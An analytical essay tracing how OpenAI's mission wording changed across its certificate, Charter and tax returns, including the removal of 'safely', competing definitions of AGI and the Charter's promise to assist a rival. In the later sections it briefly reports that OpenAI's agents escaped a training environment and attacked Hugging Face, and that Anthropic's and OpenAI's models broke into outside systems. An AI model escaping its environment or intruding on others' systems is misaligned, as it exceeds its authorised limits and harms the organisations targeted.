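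Well before the amendment, OpenAI had explained the safety case for withholding work. Days after the Charter appeared, OpenAI's strategy and communications director told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) that the same AI technology can often be used for both good and harm. He said traditional controls do not work well on AI because it spreads easily as software, runs on standard hardware and has developers all over the world. Clark wanted developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". His example was deepfakes, in which people had used AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films, and he warned that others could do the same to politicians.

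The qualifier "when applicable" weakens the petitioners' case. OpenAI never promised to open-source everything, so keeping GPT-3 closed would not by itself have breached the old clause. Critics would have to show that open-sourcing the model was "applicable" and that OpenAI had refused for a reason unrelated to the public benefit. Donors had also given to an organisation whose certificate already allowed exceptions.

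But the qualifier does not give OpenAI complete discretion over what to open-source. "Applicable" is an odd word for a safety exception, and could mean either "when appropriate" or merely "when there is something to open-source". If a Delaware court found it ambiguous, the court could consider outside evidence, including the launch post, Sutskever's email and the "About" page. The email and the "About" page support an exception for danger. The "About" page also counts against an exception for profit, as does the next sentence of the certificate, under which the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person".

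OpenAI's defenders also have to explain why it amended the wording. If "when applicable" had always allowed OpenAI to keep a model closed and sell access to it, the words before it didn't need to change. OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted to remove a doubt before the first product went on sale. Even in that case, the original wording was open to doubt, and the amendment made the commercial plan safer.

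### A binding change to a weak duty

The April 2020 amendment was a binding change. Before it, an attorney general could have asked the nonprofit's directors to justify how refusing to open-source a model benefited the public. Afterwards, the directors could answer that OpenAI was distributing the model to paying customers. The old clause's qualifiers would have made it hard for an attorney general to win a case, so OpenAI gave up a weak legal duty, but it was the only duty in the certificate that favoured open release over other ways of reaching the public.

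OpenAI changed its public commitment with the Charter's forecast and again with the deletion from its tax return for 2018. It had good reasons for the first change and announced it openly. It did not announce in either document that it would also keep research secret from competitors, but it was doing so by 2023.

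## From advancing digital intelligence to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone

In December 2015, OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Since the Charter of April 2018, its mission has been to "ensure" that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The change from "advance" to "ensure" defined OpenAI's mission by a result instead of by the work itself. A laboratory that does good research on sensible topics has advanced digital intelligence, whatever happens to the world afterwards. Under the new wording, OpenAI is answerable for more, because it could do excellent research and still fail in its mission if another company's AGI caused a catastrophe. It is also freer in how to proceed, because it could succeed without building AGI if its work helped someone else build it well.

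Nobody can meet the new standard if it is taken literally, because nobody can guarantee what a technology will do for everyone. The founders had avoided this problem in 2015 with the words "most likely". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". "Ensure" makes more sense as a duty to work toward the result.

"Digital intelligence" covered any AI, including the image-recognition systems of 2015. The newer sentence mentions only AGI, so ChatGPT's effects on schools or jobs fall outside it unless they also affect how AGI turns out. In the Charter's principles, OpenAI partly filled this gap by promising to avoid enabling harmful uses of "AI or AGI". OpenAI narrowed the focus because it expected the first AGIs to have a far greater impact than earlier AI technologies, as it wrote on its "About" page from around 2017.

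"Humanity as a whole" suggests a total, so a technology that made the world much richer but left some workers poorer could still count as benefiting humanity as a whole. "All of humanity" more naturally means everyone, although people also use it for the species collectively. In their March 2019 post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the benefits should "accrue to all of humanity", which suggests that everyone should benefit but could still refer to the species collectively. Willison found that the nonprofit dropped "as a whole" from its tax returns in 2020 and added "all of" only in the return for 2024.

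### "As widely and evenly distributed as possible"

Even if "all of humanity" means every person, the mission sentence sets no standard for how much each person should get. Suppose AGI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's income, with $10 going to each of eight billion people and the remaining $9.92 trillion going to the owners of a few companies. Everyone would benefit, but very unequally.

OpenAI's early statements did set such a standard. In the launch post, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduced that wording at the time, but the copy now on OpenAI's website ends "as possible", without "safely".

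The founders were writing there about AI itself, which they thought should be "an extension of individual human wills". By June 2016, OpenAI (2016) was promising to distribute "AI's benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, and it used the same wording in its tax returns. A company can distribute benefits while keeping the technology to itself, for example by selling access cheaply or giving money away. The 2016 wording therefore suits a laboratory that keeps its models private, though OpenAI adopted it long before it had a product to sell.

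The Charter omits the word "evenly". Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed instead to using its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding undue concentration of power. In a 2023 statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI said it wanted "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be "widely and fairly shared". This was broader than the old formula because it included a share in decisions, but people can disagree about whether a fair share is an equal one. The old formula apparently remained in OpenAI's tax returns through 2023.

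OpenAI has since returned to the idea of distributing the technology. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, list giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among the company's three main goals. They want to distribute the benefits "as widely as possible" and to give everyone "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. An opportunity for a share is a weaker promise than an even share. The goal of a personal AGI for everyone also leaves open how much computing power each person's AGI would have, which could matter more than whether everyone has one.

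### What counts as AGI

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The systems must therefore act largely without supervision and do more than half of such work better than people. OpenAI did not specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best specialists, or whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. The definition does not exempt physical work, so it seems to include building, nursing and farming. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised machines can also qualify together.

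OpenAI's 2023 statement defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition does not require autonomy or useful work.

A system could be generally smarter than humans without being AGI under the Charter. For example, it might answer questions in every field better than any human expert, but only when asked, and be unable to carry out tasks or control machines. This system would not be AGI under the Charter because it is not autonomous. If physical jobs accounted for 60% of the economic value of work and desk jobs for 40%, it would still fall short even with autonomy, because it could outperform people at no more than 40% of the work.

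A collection of specialised machines could arguably meet the Charter's definition of AGI, even though nobody would call any of them generally smarter than humans. One might drive lorries, another pick fruit, a third keep accounts, and so on. Each would work unsupervised and better than a person, and together they would cover 60% of all work by value, but none could learn anything outside its job.

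OpenAI has also used other definitions of AGI. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems", a lower bar than the Charter's "highly autonomous". In an April 2025 court filing quoted by Not for Private Gain, OpenAI described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without saying at what. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission sentence without defining AGI. The Charter's definition has the best claim to govern the company's conduct, because the restructuring agreements require the PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission.

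For some years AGI also had a commercial meaning. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit, according to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches. Reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, but the two companies removed that condition in April 2026.

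The definition came up again on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that at a briefing Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted an account of the same briefing in which Brockman said AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

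OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra comes closer to autonomy than earlier OpenAI models. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 59.3% on realistic office tasks, but only 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These scores do not compare Astra with human workers across the economy, and none of the tests involves physical work.

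Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI omitted GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, from the launch materials. GDPval comes closest to the Charter's wording, although the newsletter accepts that even a high score would not prove AGI. Astra's much-quoted 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, is weaker evidence of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the score fell to 62.7% under the standard set-up, and that the benchmark's organisers do not regard success on it as proof of AGI.

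Brockman's view is easier to defend under the 2023 definition, mainly because there is no agreed test for "generally smarter". If he is right, the mission now applies to a model OpenAI already sells, and the company would have to explain how that model benefits all of humanity.

### Who is to build it

Only the tax returns suggest that OpenAI went from helping others build AI to building it itself in 2021; the other documents are inconsistent with that change. In the earlier returns, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In the return for 2021, its mission was to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" itself.

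| Date or year covered | Document | OpenAI's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | Nonprofit's first certificate | "provide funding for research, development and distribution" |
| June 2016 | Post on technical goals | "build safe AI" |
| 2016 to 2020 | Form 990 | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| Around 2017 | "About" page | "build safe AGI" |
| April 2018 | Charter | "attempt to directly build", or work that "aids others" |
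| March 2019 | Announcement of the capped-profit company | "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" |
| 2021 to 2023 | Form 990 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" |
| 2024 | Form 990 | No builder named |

In 2016, OpenAI told the public that its mission was to build safe AI, but in its tax return for that year it told the IRS that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. In its return for 2021, OpenAI described its mission as building AI, as it had done publicly five years earlier.

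The Charter changed building AGI from the mission itself, as it had been on the "About" page, to a way of pursuing the mission. OpenAI would "attempt" to build AGI, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Under this wording, OpenAI still has to contribute. If another laboratory built beneficial AGI without its help, humanity would have what the mission promises, but OpenAI could not claim to have fulfilled the mission.

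Readers were already missing the distinction in 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported that OpenAI's mission would now be developing AGI, even though the article quoted the sentence about aiding others. OpenAI blurred it too. A 2024 copy of its "About" page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, replaces the Charter's "attempt" with "We are building safe and beneficial AGI" but keeps the clause about aiding others. An undated company profile in a directory run by Numeum, a French technology trade body, reproduces a blunter version from OpenAI: "Building safe and beneficial AGI is our mission."

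The return for 2024 no longer described building AI as the mission. On this point, its shorter mission statement is closer to the Charter than the one it replaced, although critics have mostly attacked the deletions.

### Building as a means or an end

The coalition Not for Private Gain argued in its April 2025 letter that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". Its strongest evidence was an April 2019 podcast interview in which Brockman said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." He added that the goal was to make sure AGI goes well for the world.

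In the Charter's principle of technical leadership, OpenAI argues that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI had made an earlier form of this argument on its "About" page, where it said that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". The reasoning assumes that someone will build AGI even if OpenAI doesn't, and that the leading developers will have the most influence over how it is built.

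OpenAI's policy agenda provides some evidence for this. It mentions voluntary agreements with the American and British government bodies that evaluate AI models, and governments have more reason to make such agreements with companies whose models are among the most capable. But the principle only requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, and several companies can be there at once, so OpenAI does not have to reach AGI first.

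The coalition accepts much of the argument, agreeing in the same letter that building AGI can advance the mission, since nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organisation building it. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI may give up to stay ahead. OpenAI had defended its restructuring as necessary to compete for investors and staff. The coalition replied that a competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with a rival. In its view, the main reason to prefer OpenAI was the nonprofit's legal duty to the public, which OpenAI was proposing to give up.

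That is a good objection to the December 2024 plan, but a weaker one against the final restructuring, which kept part of the nonprofit's control. In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain was still worried about OpenAI's emphasis. It wrote that a recent OpenAI policy submission could be read to mean that the company advanced its mission mainly by making useful AI tools, which would hardly distinguish it from an ordinary technology company.

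OpenAI's statements from 2025 differ on whether it matters who builds AGI. Its April court filing described a single mission, to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and did not mention who would build it. Its submission to the White House that year presented AGI as a race in which China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The coalition answered that if an American company must get there first, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American laboratory. To justify its own leadership, OpenAI would need to give a further reason why it should be the company that wins.

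The 2026 statements emphasize building more. Altman and Pachocki restate the mission and say it "means building systems that help people do more of what they choose". Their goals are an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone, but not helping another developer. Although they write that "Frontier capability is only part of the job", they describe the rest as turning that capability into tools people can use, which is close to the reading that worried the coalition.

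But they also want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, and in *Our principles* Altman expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. Such pauses would make little sense if building AGI were an end in itself. The coalition is right about the emphasis, but OpenAI still distinguishes building AGI from ensuring that it benefits everyone.

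Altman's post lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience, and adaptability. It leaves out technical leadership. Altman promised to be transparent about changes to OpenAI's operating principles, but he did not mention the Charter or explain the omission. Technical leadership remains in the Charter, so OpenAI can still rely on that principle, and critics can still hold the company to the limits that come with it.

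### How much the new wording changed

The binding amendment of April 2020 also changed what the nonprofit's directors must answer for. Under the 2015 certificate, directors could satisfy the main purpose largely by funding AI research. Under the amended certificate, an attorney general can ask whether a decision makes it less likely that AGI will benefit everyone. "Ensure" is vague, so a breach is hard to prove, but the attorney general would only have to show that the directors clearly threatened the purpose, not that they failed to guarantee it.

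OpenAI changed its public commitment when it accepted in the Charter that others might build AGI. Dropping "evenly", first from the Charter and later from the tax return, also changed that commitment, because people could have used the word to judge how OpenAI shared its gains. Replacing "help the world build" with "build" in the return for 2021 mostly changed the wording, as OpenAI had long described building as its mission elsewhere.

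The Charter's definition of AGI has not changed. The looser versions differ from it only in wording, unless OpenAI uses one of them to decide when a commitment applies, such as its promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI first.

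## The words "safe" and "safely" in the tax filings

When OpenAI put the AGI sentence into its tax return for 2024, it removed every reference to safety from the return's mission statement. Most of the criticism has been about the word "safely", which had appeared in the core sentence in only two years' returns.

In the 2015 launch post, the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", which made safety a limit on sharing. From its first tax return, the nonprofit applied the idea to the technology itself. The second sentence of the mission statement included "safe AI technology" in every return from 2016 to 2023, but the first sentence did not mention safety until the return for 2022. OpenAI cannot have filed that return before 2023, so it added "safely" to the first sentence after ChatGPT had made the company famous.

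| Year covered | Core sentence | Supporting sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 to 2020 | No reference to safety | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | No reference to safety | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | "safely benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | No reference to safety | None |

Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly wrote that "safely" was "found in every IRS filing previously". Her own year-by-year list shows the word only for 2022 and 2023. The claim would be true of "safe". The headline's figure of six changes is also one too high, because the list has six versions and therefore five changes.

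### The rest of the 2024 return

OpenAI cut the mission statement from 63 words to 13. The cut removed the references to safety, building AI, responsible deployment, wide and even distribution, and financial return. Form 990 has a space for the mission on each of its first two pages, and OpenAI used the new sentence in both.

The old wording still appears a few lines further down the second page, in OpenAI's list of accomplishments for 2024. There, OpenAI said it had formed a Safety and Security Committee because it recognised the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity". The list ends with the aim of "safe, effective, and productive" general-purpose AI, as it did in the 2023 return.

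The nonprofit's grants also went mostly to safety. Of the $7.6 million it gave away in 2024, about $6.3 million (82%) went to work listed on the return as safety or "superalignment" research, which is research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each. The grants are small compared with the budget of the company the nonprofit controls, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's overall priorities, but they show that the nonprofit still treated safety as part of its charitable work in 2024.

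### Ebrahim's argument

In a February 2026 article, Ebrahim infers that OpenAI "is making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products". He cites the deletion of "safely" and of the financial phrase, the restructuring at the same time, and a report by the technology publication Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. He adds that the change in wording is newsworthy because OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging psychological manipulation, wrongful death and assisted suicide.

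The evidence supports a suspicion more than a conclusion. The restructuring gives OpenAI a reason to care more about profit, but also an ordinary reason to tidy its documents. The lawsuits are weak evidence about the effect of the wording, because any alleged harms from before November 2025 happened while "safely" was still in the latest return. OpenAI's disbanding of the team is better evidence, since it concerns what the company does.

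Ebrahim also argues that if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly refers to safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He acknowledges that the California memorandum contains safety conditions, including the committee's power to halt a release and the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. But he doubts that the two boards can supervise each other, because all but one of their members sat on both. By October 2026, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board.

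The argument about accountability is the stronger of the two. A power to stop a release can be enforced whether or not the mission mentions safety, but directors who must consult "only the mission" have no explicit safety standard in the AGI sentence.

Ebrahim also faults the attorneys general. In the copy of his article published by Mint, he writes of California's attorney general that the memorandum "doesn't indicate whether he was aware" of the removal. This is a weak criticism, because OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025 and Altman didn't sign the 2024 tax return until 17 November. The attorney general was working from the mission in the nonprofit's certificate and would have had no finished 2024 return to compare it with. He could have consulted earlier returns, since OpenAI lists California and Delaware as states with which it must file a copy.

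Ebrahim's preferred alternatives concern ownership and would not restore the word. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate nonprofit foundation. He also cites The Philadelphia Inquirer, a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute.

### OpenAI's response

Gioino reports that OpenAI addressed the change when it announced the restructuring. OpenAI said it had "rephrased our mission" to the AGI sentence and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". It said the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

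The last part of this passage comes from OpenAI's December 2024 post, and the words about building safe AGI come from its 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company. OpenAI was explaining how it had restated its mission years earlier, not replying to Ebrahim. Neither Ebrahim nor Gioino quotes any comment from OpenAI on why it rewrote the tax return.

The statement contains the beginning of a defence, in which OpenAI describes benefit to humanity as the goal and safe AGI as the means. Ebrahim himself quotes a similar passage from OpenAI's website, where OpenAI says the mission "requires simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact".

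### Checking the defence against the certificate

The best defence of the deletion is that it brought the tax return into line with OpenAI's other documents. The AGI sentence had been the mission in the Charter since 2018 and in the nonprofit's certificate since 2020. On this account, the deletion did not change the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce.

The certificate supports this defence and goes further in one respect. The first certificate did not contain the word "safe", but the version amended in 2020 also allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute such technology". The enforceable document therefore mentioned safety before "safely" appeared in the core sentence of the tax return. Ebrahim's statement that the nonprofit's mission does not explicitly refer to safety is true of the AGI sentence, but not of the whole purpose clause.

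OpenAI does not appear to have taken the word out in 2025. Organisations filing Form 990 must report whether they have made significant changes to their governing documents since the previous return. OpenAI answered yes and described one change, the nonprofit's new name. In the California memorandum, OpenAI had also agreed to keep the mission in the amended certificate. A copy of the certificate in force since the restructuring would be better evidence than the filing or the memorandum.

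OpenAI copied the first part of its purpose into the tax return but left out the part that mentions safety. Delaware's Department of Justice included both parts when it summarised the mission in 2025. The clause about safe development is worded as something the nonprofit may do, so an attorney general has less to enforce than if it were a plain duty to act safely.

### Why the change came in 2025

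OpenAI waited a long time to make its documents consistent, if that was its only aim. It edited the mission statement in its returns for 2020, 2021 and 2022, all filed after it had adopted the AGI sentence in its certificate, and each time it kept a mission different from the certificate's. The last of these edits added a reference to safety, so the old text can't have been a forgotten paragraph that the accountants carried forward.

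The restructuring gave OpenAI a new reason to use the same mission statement everywhere. The PBC's certificate adopts the nonprofit's mission, so a second version in the tax return would have made it unclear which mission the company had adopted. On the day the restructuring closed, board chair Taylor (2025) described the mission in *Built to benefit everyone* as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". Taylor (2026) used nearly the same words the following March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The old statement also had to change because its promise about financial return no longer fitted a company with ordinary shareholders.

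Signs of hasty editing in the return support the same conclusion. The return for 2023 had called the nonprofit "the governing body for all of OpenAI". The next return called it "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean that the nonprofit governs itself. Somebody seems to have replaced the old name with the new one throughout. The second page also still contained the phrase "safely benefits humanity", which somebody trying to remove safety from the document would probably have noticed.

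This explains why OpenAI replaced the text, but not why the replacement had to omit safety. OpenAI had used a full paragraph for its mission in eight returns, so it could have added a second sentence. The directors had a chance to ask for one because, according to OpenAI, an audit committee of independent directors approves each return and the whole board receives it before filing.

### The legal weight of a mission statement on Form 990

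The IRS can use the statement when it reviews a charity's exemption, as Willison notes, but the exemption depends on the purposes in the certificate and on what the charity does. The two versions of the mission look equally charitable, so the deletion by itself gives the IRS little reason to act.

Altman also signed the return under penalty of perjury, declaring it "true, correct, and complete". This legally obliges OpenAI to describe its mission truthfully but not to achieve it, so a charity that sincerely aims at safe AI and fails has not made a false statement.

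The old returns may matter most as evidence. If OpenAI's directors approved a reckless release and argued that the certificate requires only that AGI be beneficial, an attorney general could cite the return for 2023, in which OpenAI told the IRS that its mission was AI that "safely benefits humanity". The certificate already contained the AGI sentence when Altman signed that return, which suggests that OpenAI understood its purpose to include safety. A California court would be more willing to consider this evidence than a Delaware court, which would do so only if it found the certificate ambiguous. Deleting "safely" from a later return does not withdraw the earlier ones, although OpenAI could cite the later return in its favour.

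The form also matters because outsiders have few other places to look for the nonprofit's purpose. When asked how it makes its governing documents available, OpenAI answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The tax return is far easier to find than the certificate, and Ebrahim reasonably treats the forms as a way for charities to signal their missions.

The tax filings are a poor way to check whether OpenAI is carrying out its mission. In WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, said people tend to concentrate on the finances, when an "equally important piece" is whether the product serves humanity as OpenAI envisioned. The nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the new subsidiary took over most of the work. The New York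 Times report on the return for 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), was also about the nonprofit's assets.

### Whether "benefits" already includes "safely"

An AGI that killed or subjugated people would not have benefited all of humanity, so OpenAI would have failed in its mission with or without the word "safely".

"Benefits" describes a result, whereas "safely" also covers the risks people run on the way to it. Suppose a developer releases a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Humanity may benefit enormously, but the developer did not act safely. The AGI sentence can sensibly be read to rule out such gambles, since taking a 10% chance of disaster does not *ensure* a good result. But a lawyer has to argue for that reading, and including "safely" in the text would make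 the argument unnecessary.

Another difficulty is that if "all of humanity" refers to the species collectively, an AI system could harm a few people without violating the mission, as long as it benefited humanity as a whole. A medicine can similarly benefit patients as a group and still injure some of them.

Dropping "safe AI technology" probably mattered more than dropping "safely", although it has attracted less attention. The phrase had appeared in eight returns, and from the return for 2021 onward it came with a promise to deploy the technology responsibly. Those words applied to any AI that OpenAI released, including the chatbots people already use. The AGI sentence does not clearly apply to those chatbots, and the lawsuits Ebrahim mentions are about products already on the market.

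### Which mission lost the words

Critics were still making the broad version of the claim in late 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website that grades OpenAI's compliance with the California memorandum, states that the company "Removed safety from its mission" and cites Fortune. This is true of the mission statement on Form 990 but false of the Charter. The Charter's mission sentence never contained the word, and its principles on long-term safety are still in place. The available evidence suggests the claim is also false of the nonprofit's certificate.

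*OpenAI Report Card* also lists four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved over roughly two years, including Superalignment and Preparedness, and describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These events are better evidence of the company's priorities than the wording of a tax return, though OpenAI must have dissolved some of the teams before it filed the return. Not For Private Gain, which is at least as critical of OpenAI, treated the AGI sentence as the mission in September 2026 and focused on whether directors follow it when they make safety decisions.

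Critics could find a better example in one legal document, the 2023 operating agreement of OpenAI's affiliate Aestas. It described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed". Investors agreed to that wording, but the company that replaced the old structure took its mission from the nonprofit instead.

The rewritten tax return modestly changed what OpenAI publicly committed to. OpenAI withdrew a statement that its goal was to deploy safe AI, which outsiders could have quoted against it whenever one of its current products caused harm. The Charter still commits OpenAI to AGI safety, and the restructuring agreements require the company to use the Charter's principles. Removing only "safely" would have been closer to a change in wording, because OpenAI had added the word two returns earlier without taking on any new legal duty.

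## The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It made this commitment because it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The commitment was never part of the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns, so the 2024 rewording of that statement did not affect it.

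Suppose the leading laboratory needs six months to test its system properly and its only rival is three months behind. If the leader does all the testing, the rival overtakes it, so both have a reason to cut their testing short. If the rival instead drops out and lends the leader its researchers and computers, the leader can take the full six months. The promise could also help before anyone is close to AGI, because other laboratories have less reason to hurry if they believe OpenAI will stand aside.

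In its 2023 statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI cited the clause as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome, along with the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's power to override for-profit interests. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and reduced the nonprofit's power, but OpenAI did not change the clause.

### What the conditions leave open

The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a project meets the conditions, so OpenAI decides. A rival has no right to invoke the clause, and OpenAI did not promise to consult a regulator or an outside expert.

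"Value-aligned" presumably means sharing the Charter's aims, but OpenAI did not define it. There is a hint in the May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, in which OpenAI warned that for-profit companies without a charitable mission might come to control AGI. Its lawyers included Musk's xAI in that group even though xAI was a public benefit corporation. If a project needs a charitable mission to count as value-aligned, few of OpenAI's main competitors are likely to qualify. "Safety-conscious" is even vaguer and could mean anything from publishing a safety policy to holding back a profitable model.

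OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of being close to AGI. It wrote only that this "might be" a typical trigger, so OpenAI would not automatically have to act if a rival reached that threshold. It also did not say who would estimate the chance, or whether "success" means building AGI at all or building it first.

The meaning of "success" matters a great deal when several projects are competing. For example, OpenAI and four equally matched rivals might all be certain to build AGI within two years. If success means being first, each has a 20% chance, so none reaches the threshold, however near AGI is. If success means building AGI at all, all five pass the threshold together, so no rival has come close before OpenAI. The clause works as intended only if one project is well ahead of the others.

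The Charter is just as unclear about what OpenAI would have to do. To stop competing, it might need to end only its most advanced training runs, or also withdraw ChatGPT. Assistance could mean sharing safety research, lending computing power or handing over a trained model. OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", which it would have to negotiate when both sides had the most at stake. Antitrust law could also hinder an agreement between two leading companies not to compete. OpenAI had a good reason to be flexible in 2018, since nobody could have written sensible terms for an unknown rival and a technology that did not exist.

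### Applying the clause to Anthropic

The most plausible candidate for a rival that OpenAI would assist is probably Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which was founded by former OpenAI employees. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) called this structure standard for AGI laboratories.

The evidence on whether Anthropic is safety-conscious is mixed. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the US government unfettered military access to its AI, and that the government then labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore accepted a real setback to keep a limit on its technology. But the coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have broken into other organisations'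 systems. The coalition considers OpenAI's incident the more serious, so OpenAI could hardly use Anthropic's break-ins to disqualify it.

Anthropic could plausibly also meet the condition of being close to AGI. In March 2025, it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By 2026, that date was well within two years. However, the forecast was about AI in general, not Anthropic's own chances, and its definition of powerful AI differs from the Charter's definition of AGI.

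The promise applies only if the rival comes close to AGI *before* OpenAI does. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, Anthropic can no longer get there first. If he is wrong, OpenAI would still have to conclude that Anthropic was ahead, but it was telling investors otherwise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent them a note in April, after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos.

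A lead in computing capacity does not prove that OpenAI was closer to AGI, and an outsider might reasonably have thought that Anthropic was ahead that month. But the clause depends on OpenAI's judgement, and by its own account OpenAI had no obligation to Anthropic under the clause in 2026. A company that is raising money has strong reasons not to decide that it is behind.

| Condition | Evidence about Anthropic | Met in 2026? |
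| --- | --- | --- |
| Value-aligned | A PBC, but OpenAI may require a charitable mission | Arguable |
| Safety-conscious | Refused unrestricted military use; its models broke into outside systems | Probably |
| Close to AGI | Expected powerful AI by early 2027 | Plausible |
| Before OpenAI | OpenAI claimed a computing lead in April; Brockman claimed AGI in September | No, on OpenAI's account |

### What legal force the clause has

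Until October 2025, the operating agreement gave the clause contractual backing by putting the Charter ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain argued in May 2025 that the attorneys general could enforce that priority through the nonprofit, which managed the company. The coalition listed the clause among six safeguards at stake in the restructuring and asked OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate that directors owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter.

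OpenAI did not put the clause in the certificate. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it agreed instead that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. The only action this sentence plainly requires is publication. The Delaware Department of Justice described a stronger commitment, under which the PBC's mission includes "using the principles" in the Charter.

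If OpenAI took the Charter down, California's attorney general would have a simple case. The case would be harder if OpenAI left the Charter up but kept competing with a rival that seemed to meet every condition. The attorney general would have to show that "will use" is a promise and not just a description, and that OpenAI had misjudged whether the conditions were met.

The California memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not include its text. OpenAI could argue that a revised Charter at the same address would satisfy the memorandum, and the attorney general could answer that he agreed to the version published in October 2025. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent.

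How much the clause constrains decisions inside the company depends on whether stopping competition with a rival is a safety and security issue. If it is, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. If it is ordinary business strategy, they can also consider shareholders, who would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue.

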